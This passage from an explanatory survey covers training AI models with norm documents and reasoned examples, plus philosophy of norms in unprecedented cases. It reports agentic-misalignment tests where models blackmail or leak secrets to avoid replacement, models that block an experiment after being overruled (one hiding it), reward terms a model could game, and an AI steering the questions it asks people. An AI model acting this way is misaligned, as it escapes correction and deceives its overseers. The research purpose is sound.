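Each term is the strength of the intended value after that training. The interaction is zero if the documents have the same effect with or without the cheese conversations. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a clear interaction for the American value but none for affordability. The check was approximate because some original materials were unavailable and each condition had only one training run. The results suggest that documents can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but not reliably in models of this size.

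### From conversations to actions

In Li and colleagues' main test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

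The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, so the model had to apply what it learned to a long task with tools. The table shows how often two models took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment training from the experiment | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the examples alone came close to the result of combining them. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, they found rates of 3% and 11% for the combination, so this result holds up well.

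With the documents, Qwen2.5 also reached a comparable result using about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data. But when Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 examples with written-out reasoning, Qwen3 got close to zero without any documents. The rival hypothesis may therefore be right when examples are plentiful, at least for a test as easy as this one had become.

Another experiment compared reasons with rules, using three specs that shared the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and the third added many subrules instead. The second and third were equally long, and training used the same amount of text for all three. Adding either reasons or subrules reduced harmful actions.

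Reasons did more than subrules to reduce one particular error, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. For instance, an agent might cite a duty to protect the company to justify blackmailing a manager who plans to replace the agent. In Qwen2.5, this error fell from 20% with the plain rules to 2% with reasons and 12% with subrules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and 2% with subrules. Explanations apparently helped the models read the rules as their writers intended, but the experiment does not justify giving reasons instead of detailed rules.

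### Good conduct with and without ethical reasoning

In similar tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than some part of the training that had accidentally encouraged blackmail. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and its lessons did not carry over to agents that use tools. The norm against blackmail was the same in both settings, but the task and the environment were different.

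The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar setting falls back on what it learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test that supports this view, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They then tried to close the gap with different kinds of training data. Some of the data was nearly identical to the test, in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

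| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The agent behaved well in every near-copy. To get examples with better reasoning, the researchers told the model that wrote them to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and respect human decisions, then removed these instructions before training. Limiting each dataset to 8,000 examples gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

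The plain examples also contained some reasoning, though. In one, the agent analyses its goals and notes that it faces an ethical dilemma, but gives less thought to its obligations. The experiment therefore compares better ethical reasoning with worse. The instructions may also have improved the examples in other ways, so the fall from 15% to 3% cannot be attributed to the reasons alone.

The advice data are the more impressive case of transfer. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, yet training on them improved what Claude did when it had to act. Most of the improvement depended on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training.

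When a model had trained on near-copies of the test, a good score on that test was weak evidence that the norm had transferred to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such data, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did, whose training used the newer methods. The experimental model trained on the advice data also did better on a broad assessment of conduct than the models trained on near-copies.

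In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that stories help because the narrator can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions, but they are unsure which features of the stories mattered.

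Some of their other evidence favours the rival hypothesis. When they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training, the model improved faster on the tests of agents, even though the requests didn't call for the tools and the training included no further explanation of the norm. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, similarly report that rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios improved behaviour beyond the domains used in training. Varied practice can evidently produce some of the transfer that other researchers try to achieve by teaching reasons.

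### New tests of the improved models

Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new situations in which these and other models would misbehave. In one, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment because it would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. The team has overruled the agent, and the experiment is about to run.

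Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Claude models told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, partly by adjusting the scenario to Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these are not typical rates and are not a basis for ranking the models.

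The result still shows a limit of teaching reasons. The models acted on an ethical concern that the scenario had given them, and they exceeded their authority. A model may understand why consent matters and still misjudge when to leave a decision to someone else. Anthropic's training may not be the cause, since models from several other companies also intervened.

### Conflicting examples and undemonstrated rules

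In the experiments described so far, the examples agreed with the documents. Baines and colleagues investigated what happens when the two disagree, using an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any required specialty. The qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year has priority, and further rules break ties. Another set of documents described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew.

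After midtraining, every model learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. Most answers were a single line naming the crew, with no explanation. The test used voyages where the two principles favoured different crews. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, chose the charter's crew. For the last two columns, the choice in 164 of the training examples (2%) instead fitted only one principle.

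| Midtraining | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour the lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 77% | 5% |

With ambiguous examples, the charter documents worked as intended, much as the documents about cheese had. But with the 164 examples that favoured low prices, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, down from 90%. A model trained on about five times as many charter tokens still followed the charter only 17% of the time. The effect was weaker in the opposite direction. With 164 examples that favoured the charter, the model trained on the price documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%, and the charter's crew 38% of the time.

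In another experiment, all the examples followed the charter, but two of its seven rules for choosing a crew never affected the answer. One was the limit of three voyages a week, and the other gave priority to crews that had deferred more often. The charter documents described both. In tests where one of these rules decided the answer, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Both models almost always followed the rules that the examples had demonstrated, with or without the documents.

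The documents had also contained worked cases of clerks applying the two rules. When the researchers replaced these with general descriptions, the documents helped less. In an experiment with a smaller model and ambiguous examples, documents with worked cases raised obedience to the charter from 22% to 65%, while documents without them raised it only to 37%.

The researchers found similar problems with an invented programming language, "Python 4". Its documents described eight unusual rules, such as ending each line with two semicolons, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them. In GLM-4.5-Air, fine-tuning raised the use of the demonstrated rules from 76% to 91%, but use of the others fell from 75% to 50%. The models often solved the problem another way, such as by multiplying matrices with ordinary lists instead of the built-in operator. Hundreds of solutions that never used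 the operator may have taught the model to do without it.

Asking the models about the charter did not reveal how well they followed it. The model that obeyed it 90% of the time and the one that obeyed it 13% of the time did about equally well on a quiz about its rules. Both could list the criteria, and on general questions they chose following rules over making money about equally often. Another model, trained to reason before answering, sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. In NormGym, too, a small model learned to judge violations much better than it learned to avoid them.

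### Why the results differ

One difference is how informative the conflicting examples were. In the trading world, 8,028 of the 8,192 examples (98%) fitted both "choose the cheapest crew" and "follow the charter". The other 164 fitted only the first, so only they could show which principle mattered. A model that switched to low prices had learned the principle that best explained its examples. In the clinic, a single demonstrator crossing an empty blue floor would be just as informative.

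This can't be the whole explanation. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured the lowest price and the rest were ambiguous. Both principles fitted these examples equally well, yet most of the documents' benefit disappeared.

They also added conflicting examples to Li and colleagues' test of harmful conduct. When 2% of the examples conflicted with the spec and the other 98% clearly supported it, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents. With 20% conflicting examples, the rate reached 67%, about where the model had started. The documents therefore gave real but far from complete protection against a small amount of bad data.

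The documents also differed in content. Li and colleagues' best specs gave reasons for individual rules, while the charter documents mainly described clerks whose purpose is to apply the charter exactly. One document gives a reason to follow the charter as a whole, which is that strict obedience lets auditors reconstruct every decision later. But nobody could infer from this that a crew may make only three voyages a week before it stops qualifying. To obey that rule, the model had to remember it and apply it without practice. The low scores on undemonstrated rules are therefore strong evidence against relying on descriptions of conduct, but weaker evidence against teaching reasons.

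The models' earlier training probably mattered too. Every large language model's training data includes many texts that condemn blackmail, so a document about shutdown and good judgement can build on a norm the model has already learned. The charter was new to all the models. After training on ambiguous examples without charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew 55% of the time and the charter's crew 37% of the time, so the charter documents had to counter an existing preference for the cheapest crew. A care home's custom about the snack table is more like the charter than the norm against blackmail, because it is local and hard to guess.

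Finally, the examples in the trading world gave answers without reasoning. The researchers added phrases to show that the clerk had acted under the charter, but this made little difference. These phrases name the charter without explaining the choice, so they are a poor substitute for the reasoning in Anthropic's examples. A closer comparison would give a reason for each rule of the charter, fine-tune a model on answers that use those reasons, and test it on rules the answers did not demonstrate and with conflicting examples.

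Differences in the reinforcement learning used may explain another disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but their training rewarded harmless behaviour and so supported what the documents taught. Baines and colleagues rewarded correct answers on ambiguous voyages. After that training, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points when the model answered without reasoning first.

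Results from other studies are also mixed. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) found that fine-tuning improved conduct on all their alignment tests, midtraining improved it on most, and the two often worked better together. According to Baines and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the models learned to reason, and there was no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

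### Moral rewards in games and dilemmas

A few experiments are closer to the usual norm objective because they reward a language model for its choices. Tennant and colleagues, in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), trained models on repeated games in which a table gives both players' payoffs for every combination of choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers added utilitarian and deontological moral rewards. A utilitarian reward could be the players' combined payoff, while a deontological one could penalize betraying a partner who has just cooperated.

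The trained models' moral behaviour carried over to other games of the same type. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, accept this result but object that the test was not very demanding, because the training was long and the new games were similar to the old ones. A payoff table also lists the consequences of every choice, whereas a person in a care home has to work them out.

An and Du used written dilemmas instead, with options that Claude Sonnet 4 had labelled according to three moral theories. In one, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian choice was to kill, while deontology, which judges acts by duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethics, which judges them by what a person of good character would do, both favoured refusing. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each theory on 119 dilemmas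 where the theories disagreed, then tested each copy on 50 others.

The reward was 3 points for the choice that fitted the theory, −1 for the other choice and −3 for an unclear answer. The model also earned 0.3 points for each word associated with the theory, up to a limit of 2 points. Even with the full bonus, the wrong choice earned only 1 point, less than the 3 or more for the right choice. But a model can earn the bonus by mentioning duties or consequences without using them to decide. An and Du did not compare this reward with one for choices alone, so their results can't show that rewarding these words helped.

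The score for the utilitarian theory rose from 0.207 to 0.964, an increase of 0.757, and the score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657, an increase of 0.450. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement. The untrained model already favoured that theory, with a score of 0.586. These scores are not percentages of correct answers. An and Du calculated them as

score(f) = exp(s_f/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + exp(s₃/τ)]

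where s_f is the share of choices that fit theory f, and τ is a constant. A small τ magnifies small differences. If τ were 0.1, a model whose choices fitted all three theories half the time would score 0.33 for each. Changing five of the 50 choices so that the utilitarian share rose to 60%, while the other shares stayed the same, would raise the utilitarian score to 0.58.

The scores also come from the version of each model, during training, that did best on the test dilemmas. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then declined. All the dilemmas came from one collection and offered two options, so the experiment shows transfer only to new dilemmas of the same kind.

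*Pedagogical Games* (2026) tested a larger change of setting by training language models with explicit moral rewards on numerical games that contained no moral language. In unrelated interactive environments, the trained models took up to 35% fewer harmful actions, although the training never explained why they should cooperate. The reduction occurred only when the training used repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common pool, and only when the games were of a suitable difficulty for the model. Two-player games about returning favours did not have the effect. The researchers wrote the moral rewards themselves, so errors in a learned norm reward could not interfere.

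## Arguments about situations no human has faced

In the experiments so far, people could supply a correct answer. Researchers had written the rule, or annotators had labelled the case. Some situations have no such answer because nothing like them has ever happened, and the evidence about them consists of arguments and thought experiments. The central argument is about norm priors, though it applies to any learned norm objective:

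1. A norm prior summarizes past human judgements.
2. Some situations differ from all past ones in ways that matter to the norm.
3. Past judgements do not settle what the norm requires in those situations.
4. The prior's verdict there therefore reflects how the model extrapolates, and not what people have judged.

### Copied voters

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a future in which computers run minds with experiences and interests. Software is easy to copy, so one such mind could become thousands. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves exactly, societies would change their constitutions to stop people from winning elections by making copies of themselves.

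Suppose a town is voting on whether to build a road through its park. Of its 1,000 voters, 400 support the road and 600 oppose it. Before the vote, one supporter makes 300 copies of herself, each an adult with her memories and opinions. The result depends on what "one person, one vote" means:

| Reading | For the road | Against |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each adult mind | 700 | 600 |
| One vote for each adult who was born, shared with any copies | 400 | 600 |

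In past elections, every voter had one birth and one mind, so the per-mind and per-birth readings agree on all of them. A learner that compares the readings by Bayes' rule therefore ends with the same odds it started with, however many elections the data contain. How it treats the copies depends on whatever made one reading more probable initially, such as the design of the model. The cheese preferences that fitted both affordability and attachment to America posed the same problem, but the researchers could write documents that supplied the intended value, whereas nobody has settled on an intended value for the copies.

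There are good arguments for both readings. Under the per-birth reading, a copy who might live for another 40 years, pay taxes and change her mind about roads would have 1/301 of a vote. But under the per-mind reading, anyone who can pay for enough computers can buy an election. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Regulation would preserve the per-mind reading but restrict the freedom to reproduce, which is another norm.

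Teaching a model the reasons for equal voting would not resolve this. Equal votes recognize that people have equal status, and they also prevent the rich from buying extra influence. The same rule has served both purposes until now, but copying people brings them into conflict. It also becomes unclear what counts as a person, since Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the original.

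The case does show that the first premise is too simple. A prior learned from broad text also summarizes judgements about imaginary situations, and people have already written about this one. *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion, asked what should happen to democracy if people could copy themselves repeatedly. A language model may well have trained on such discussions. But they record a few people's guesses about a society none of them has lived in, and those people disagree.

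### What past use of a word can settle

*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses a 1958 debate between H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller about an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear applications, such as cars, and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. On this view, an ordinary adult is in the core of "person" and a copied voter is in the penumbra. A norm prior could then be reliable in the core but have little basis for its verdicts in the penumbra.

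Fuller replied that the language of a rule can never determine the outcome alone. His counterexample was a working army truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but whether the rule should exclude it depends on what the rule is for. If Fuller is right, a model that has learned only how people use the word "vehicle" can go wrong even in core cases. Asking about purpose would probably settle the case of the truck, which threatens nobody's safety or quiet, but not the case of the copied voter, where the purposes conflict.

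Hart thought that some uncertainty was unavoidable. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, attributes it to a limit in the nature of language called open texture, a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* recounts Waismann's examples, which include a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears and radioactive gold. If a cat grew to an enormous size, people might not know whether to go on calling it a cat. Definitions remove doubt only about the kinds of cases their writers thought of. The usual definition of gold distinguishes it from other metals, but it was not written with a new kind of radiation in mind. Similarly, an electoral law can specify age, citizenship and residence without mentioning copies.

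*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters for norm models. If the concept of a person already applies to copies in a definite way that people have yet to work out, a model's verdict can be right or wrong, and careful questioning might reveal which. If the concept has no definite application to copies, the model has nothing to discover, and somebody has to decide whether copies count as people.

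In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the same past evidence can fit conflicting generalizations. Roughly, an object is grue if someone examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. If the date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Goodman proposed preferring words that people have often used successfully in predictions, such as "green". This would exclude a voting rule such as "one vote per mind until 2030 and none afterwards", but it doesn't help to choose between the per-mind and per-birth readings, which both use ordinary words.

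Saul Kripke found a related puzzle in Wittgenstein's work. The puzzle involves a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Their past answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation Kripke defined that gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, the person will say 125, but Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about their past answers or thoughts shows that they had meant addition and not quus.

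These puzzles alone don't discredit a norm prior, because they apply as much to an ordinary election next week as to an election with copies, and people have no trouble counting ordinary votes. In the solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, a person counts as following a rule when their answers agree with those of their community, which corrects their mistakes. This suggests a difference between the two elections, since people agree about sums and ordinary ballots but no community has reached agreement about copies. The argument against a norm prior is therefore much stronger when it rests on conflicting readings that sensible people defend than when it rests on the mere possibility of strange ones.

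### Moral reactions to unfamiliar problems

A psychological version of the argument applies to people. Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares emotional moral reactions to a camera's automatic settings. These reactions work well only if genes, culture or personal experience have shaped them for the problem at hand. Greene argues that it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they were reliable on problems for which none of these sources provides adequate experience, and recommends relying more on conscious reasoning there.

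Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, adds that good intuitions require representative cases to learn from and a trainer whose feedback matches what the learner's evaluators value. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone to fish in the Mediterranean, but not to ice fish in Manitoba. Greene also contrasts a rat that learns a maze by habit, turning right when it leaves a red room, with a rat that builds a mental map. If someone moves the cheese, the first rat keeps turning right, while the second can update its map and plan a new route.

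A norm prior that attaches a score directly to the description of an act is like the rat with the habit. It may have learned to score "a registered adult casts a ballot" favorably when every voter had been born separately, and it would give the copies the same score even though the consequences have changed. A model that reasoned about consequences could detect the change, but it would still need to know which consequences are bad, and that is what the disagreement over copies is about. Greene acknowledges a similar limit, since even a rat with a map will keep eating a slow poison if neither the map nor its sense of reward reflects the harm.

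The most obvious weakness in Greene's argument is the word "unfamiliar". Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, argues that there is no workable way to identify unfamiliar problems. A first driving lesson is new, but the learner already knows how to judge distances and read signs, and has probably spent years as a passenger. Almost every decision combines familiar parts in a new context. Familiarity also varies between people. A daughter of climate scientists, for example, may have thought about climate change all her life. Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the concept.

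*Cognitive Miracles*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, raises a related difficulty. People who have never seen a cartoon seem to have no trouble following how its objects move. They rely on general mental principles that work in the new setting even though they are false as physics. Whether a case is unfamiliar in the relevant sense therefore depends on how the learner works as well as how odd the case looks.

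Greene suggests treating disagreement as a sign that a problem is unfamiliar. If people who know the facts still disagree about what to do, at least some of their intuitions are probably unreliable. Dale objects that people disagree about familiar problems too. This is true, but it is a weaker objection to a rule for AI agents than to Greene's conclusions about ethics, because a false alarm does little harm if disagreement only prompts an agent to consult someone.

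Engineers also have an advantage over psychologists, because they can search a model's training data for similar cases, while nobody can list everything a person has inherited from genes and culture. But engineers still have to decide what counts as similar. A search for "adult voter with a valid registration" would find millions of cases and make the copies seem entirely familiar.

### When the parts of a concept come apart

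The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when features that people covered with one label stop occurring together. *Reward splintering for AI design* applies the idea to rewards, with happiness as its main example. Happy people tend to smile, feel content and say in surveys that they are happy. Suppose an AI earns reward when people click a button to say they are happy with an interaction. In the training data, people who click also smile. Later, someone smiles but leaves without clicking, and someone else clicks out of boredom. The training data do not show whether the reward was supposed to track smiling or clicking.

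"Person" covers a similar bundle of features, including a body, a birth, a set of memories and an independent opinion. Copying separates these features, and the people who wrote "one person, one vote" might be as uncertain as the model about how the rule applies to copies. By contrast, researchers could identify the error of the feeding robot that had learned to move its spoon in one direction, because everyone knew that the food belonged in the mouth.

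The post proposes a way for an AI to detect the problem. The AI considers many candidate rewards r and gives each a weight f(r) = exp(−d − c), where d measures how badly r fits the labelled data and c measures how complicated r is. It then calculates

splintering = Σ f(r) · m(r) − m( Σ f(r) · r )

where m is the highest expected score that any policy could achieve under a given reward. The first term adds up what the AI could achieve if it served each candidate separately. The second is the most it can achieve for all of them together with a single policy.

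Suppose that in the town's election, counting each copy's vote scores 1 on the per-mind reading and 0 on the per-birth reading, and making the copies share one vote scores the reverse. If each reading has a weight of 0.5, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so the measure is 0.5. In an ordinary election, counting every ballot once scores 1 on both readings, so the measure is 0. The AI would therefore notice that the town's election differs from an ordinary one.

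But the result depends heavily on how complexity is measured. If the per-birth reading scores 3 points higher for complexity, its weight is only about 5% of the other's. With weights of 1 and 0.05, the conflict measure is 1.05 − 1 = 0.05, which might be too small to trigger a warning. Whether the AI recognizes the dispute would then depend on how its designers chose to measure complexity, which has nothing to do with voting. The conflict measure also can't detect a conflict with a reading that is missing from the AI's list of candidates.

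The AI's own behaviour can also separate features. The post gives the example of an AI whose goal is to enforce the law. The AI cannot change the law during training, but a powerful AI might be able to change it to make it easier to enforce. The post recommends extra caution in such cases. An agent able to copy minds would need the same caution, since it could create a situation where its own norms no longer give a clear answer.

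### General principles and analogies

Existing norms can settle some unprecedented cases. Nobody has created a digital mind to suffer for an audience's entertainment, but Bostrom and Shulman state simply that people should not. The ordinary norm against cruelty covers the case if the mind can suffer. A model that had learned to object to suffering in general would judge the case correctly, but one that had learned a list of possible victims might not. The third premise is therefore false for any new case where all reasonable readings of a norm agree.

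This reply works only if people accept a principle more general than their past cases, the model learns that principle and not a narrower substitute, and the principle's terms still apply to the new situation. Shulman and Bostrom offer two such principles, that beings with the same functions and conscious experience should have the same moral status regardless of what they are made of, and regardless of how they came to exist. These principles count against a law that gives digital minds less moral status just because they run on silicon.

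However, they do not determine how many votes the copies should have. Bostrom and Shulman point out that beings with equal moral status may still deserve different treatment, and suggest that copies from illegal mass production might face limits on their political power. In an earlier paper, they propose asking whether people would accept the same arrangement for humans in similar circumstances. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would probably restrict reproduction, so similar restrictions on digital minds may be acceptable. This test exposes double standards, but a town could pass it under either reading if it treated copied humans and copied software alike.

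*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* doubts that adapting existing principles is the right approach. It compares the list to updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights when the whole set of concepts behind that document will not survive advanced AI. If so, general principles may break down along with the particular norms they were supposed to extend. The objection is speculative, but it identifies a real weakness in the reply, since a principle about individuals is of limited use when it is unclear how many individuals there are.

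Courts often handle new cases by analogy. The legal philosopher Bix describes Hart's method as starting with a plain example, such as a car in the park, and comparing the doubtful case with it. A copied voter resembles an identical twin, since twins develop from a single fertilized egg and each gets a vote, but she also resembles someone who has filled in the same ballot 301 times. The method works only if the court can say which resemblance matters, which usually requires knowing the rule's purpose.

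Courts also have procedures that a norm model lacks. They hear both sides and give reasons, and a higher court or a legislature can reverse them. Even so, *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* raises a problem of fairness. If judges make new law when they decide unclear cases, then a man they fine for taking something that may not count as a vehicle into the park is punished under a rule that did not exist when he acted. A norm model that penalizes people based on its own analogies would be unfair in the same way, and might do this in thousands of places before anyone could appeal.

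### Abstaining, asking and making new norms

An agent could instead decline to judge, but it would first have to recognize that the case is new, which may be hard. Suppose software checks the town's electoral roll. Each of the 301 entries shows an adult with a local address and a valid registration, so none is unusual by itself. Together, the identical names and dates of birth look like fraud, a familiar problem, and the software may confidently reject 300 ballots. Several norm models trained on the same records would probably agree. The case is new because 301 minds share one birth, and rolls don't record how many minds share a birth because the number has always been one.

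Abstaining also requires a harmless default. If the software leaves out the 300 copies' ballots, the road loses by 600 to 400, just as it does under the per-birth reading. If it postpones the election, the park stays as it is, which is what the road's opponents want. Abstaining makes more sense for a robot that can wait outside a room than for a system that has to declare a result.

The agent might ask people what to do. In one experiment, asking about hypothetical states helped agents avoid traps, but the user was simulated and knew the right answer. In the election, people's answers may depend on how the question is worded. People asked "Should a woman lose her vote because someone else shares her memories?" may favor the per-mind reading, while people asked "Should a rich man be able to buy 300 votes?" may favor the per-birth one.

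*Reward splintering for AI design* warns that an AI able to predict how people will answer each question would come close to choosing its own reward and getting people to approve it. The post suggests teaching the AI which questions people consider manipulative, but acknowledges that a powerful enough AI could predict and influence those judgements too. People could then teach it nothing more, and it would have to rely on its own judgements. Asking people therefore works best when their opinions are reasonably stable, or when someone other than the AI writes the questions.

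The remaining reply is that no model should settle such a case, because making new norms is a job for legislatures and other institutions. This fits Bostrom and Shulman's view that society must change either its voting rules or its rules on creating minds. Once a legislature has chosen, the agent can be given the rule and can eventually learn from a record of decisions, as it would with any other norm.

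This reply depends on timing. If 2,000 copies already live in the town, letting them vote on the new rule would probably decide it in their favour, and excluding them would assume they have no right to vote. It is easier to agree on a rule before anyone knows who will have copies. The choice would also have effects beyond elections. One commenter in *Ideas wanted* predicted that giving every copy a vote would severely restrict legal copying, even though copies would be very useful to anyone rich enough to run them.

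The agent must also be open to correction. An agent with a frozen norm prior would keep applying its own extrapolation after the legislature had rejected it, unless engineers retrained the model or gave it the new rule. Legislatures can take years to act, so the agent will need a provisional rule for any election held in the meantime.
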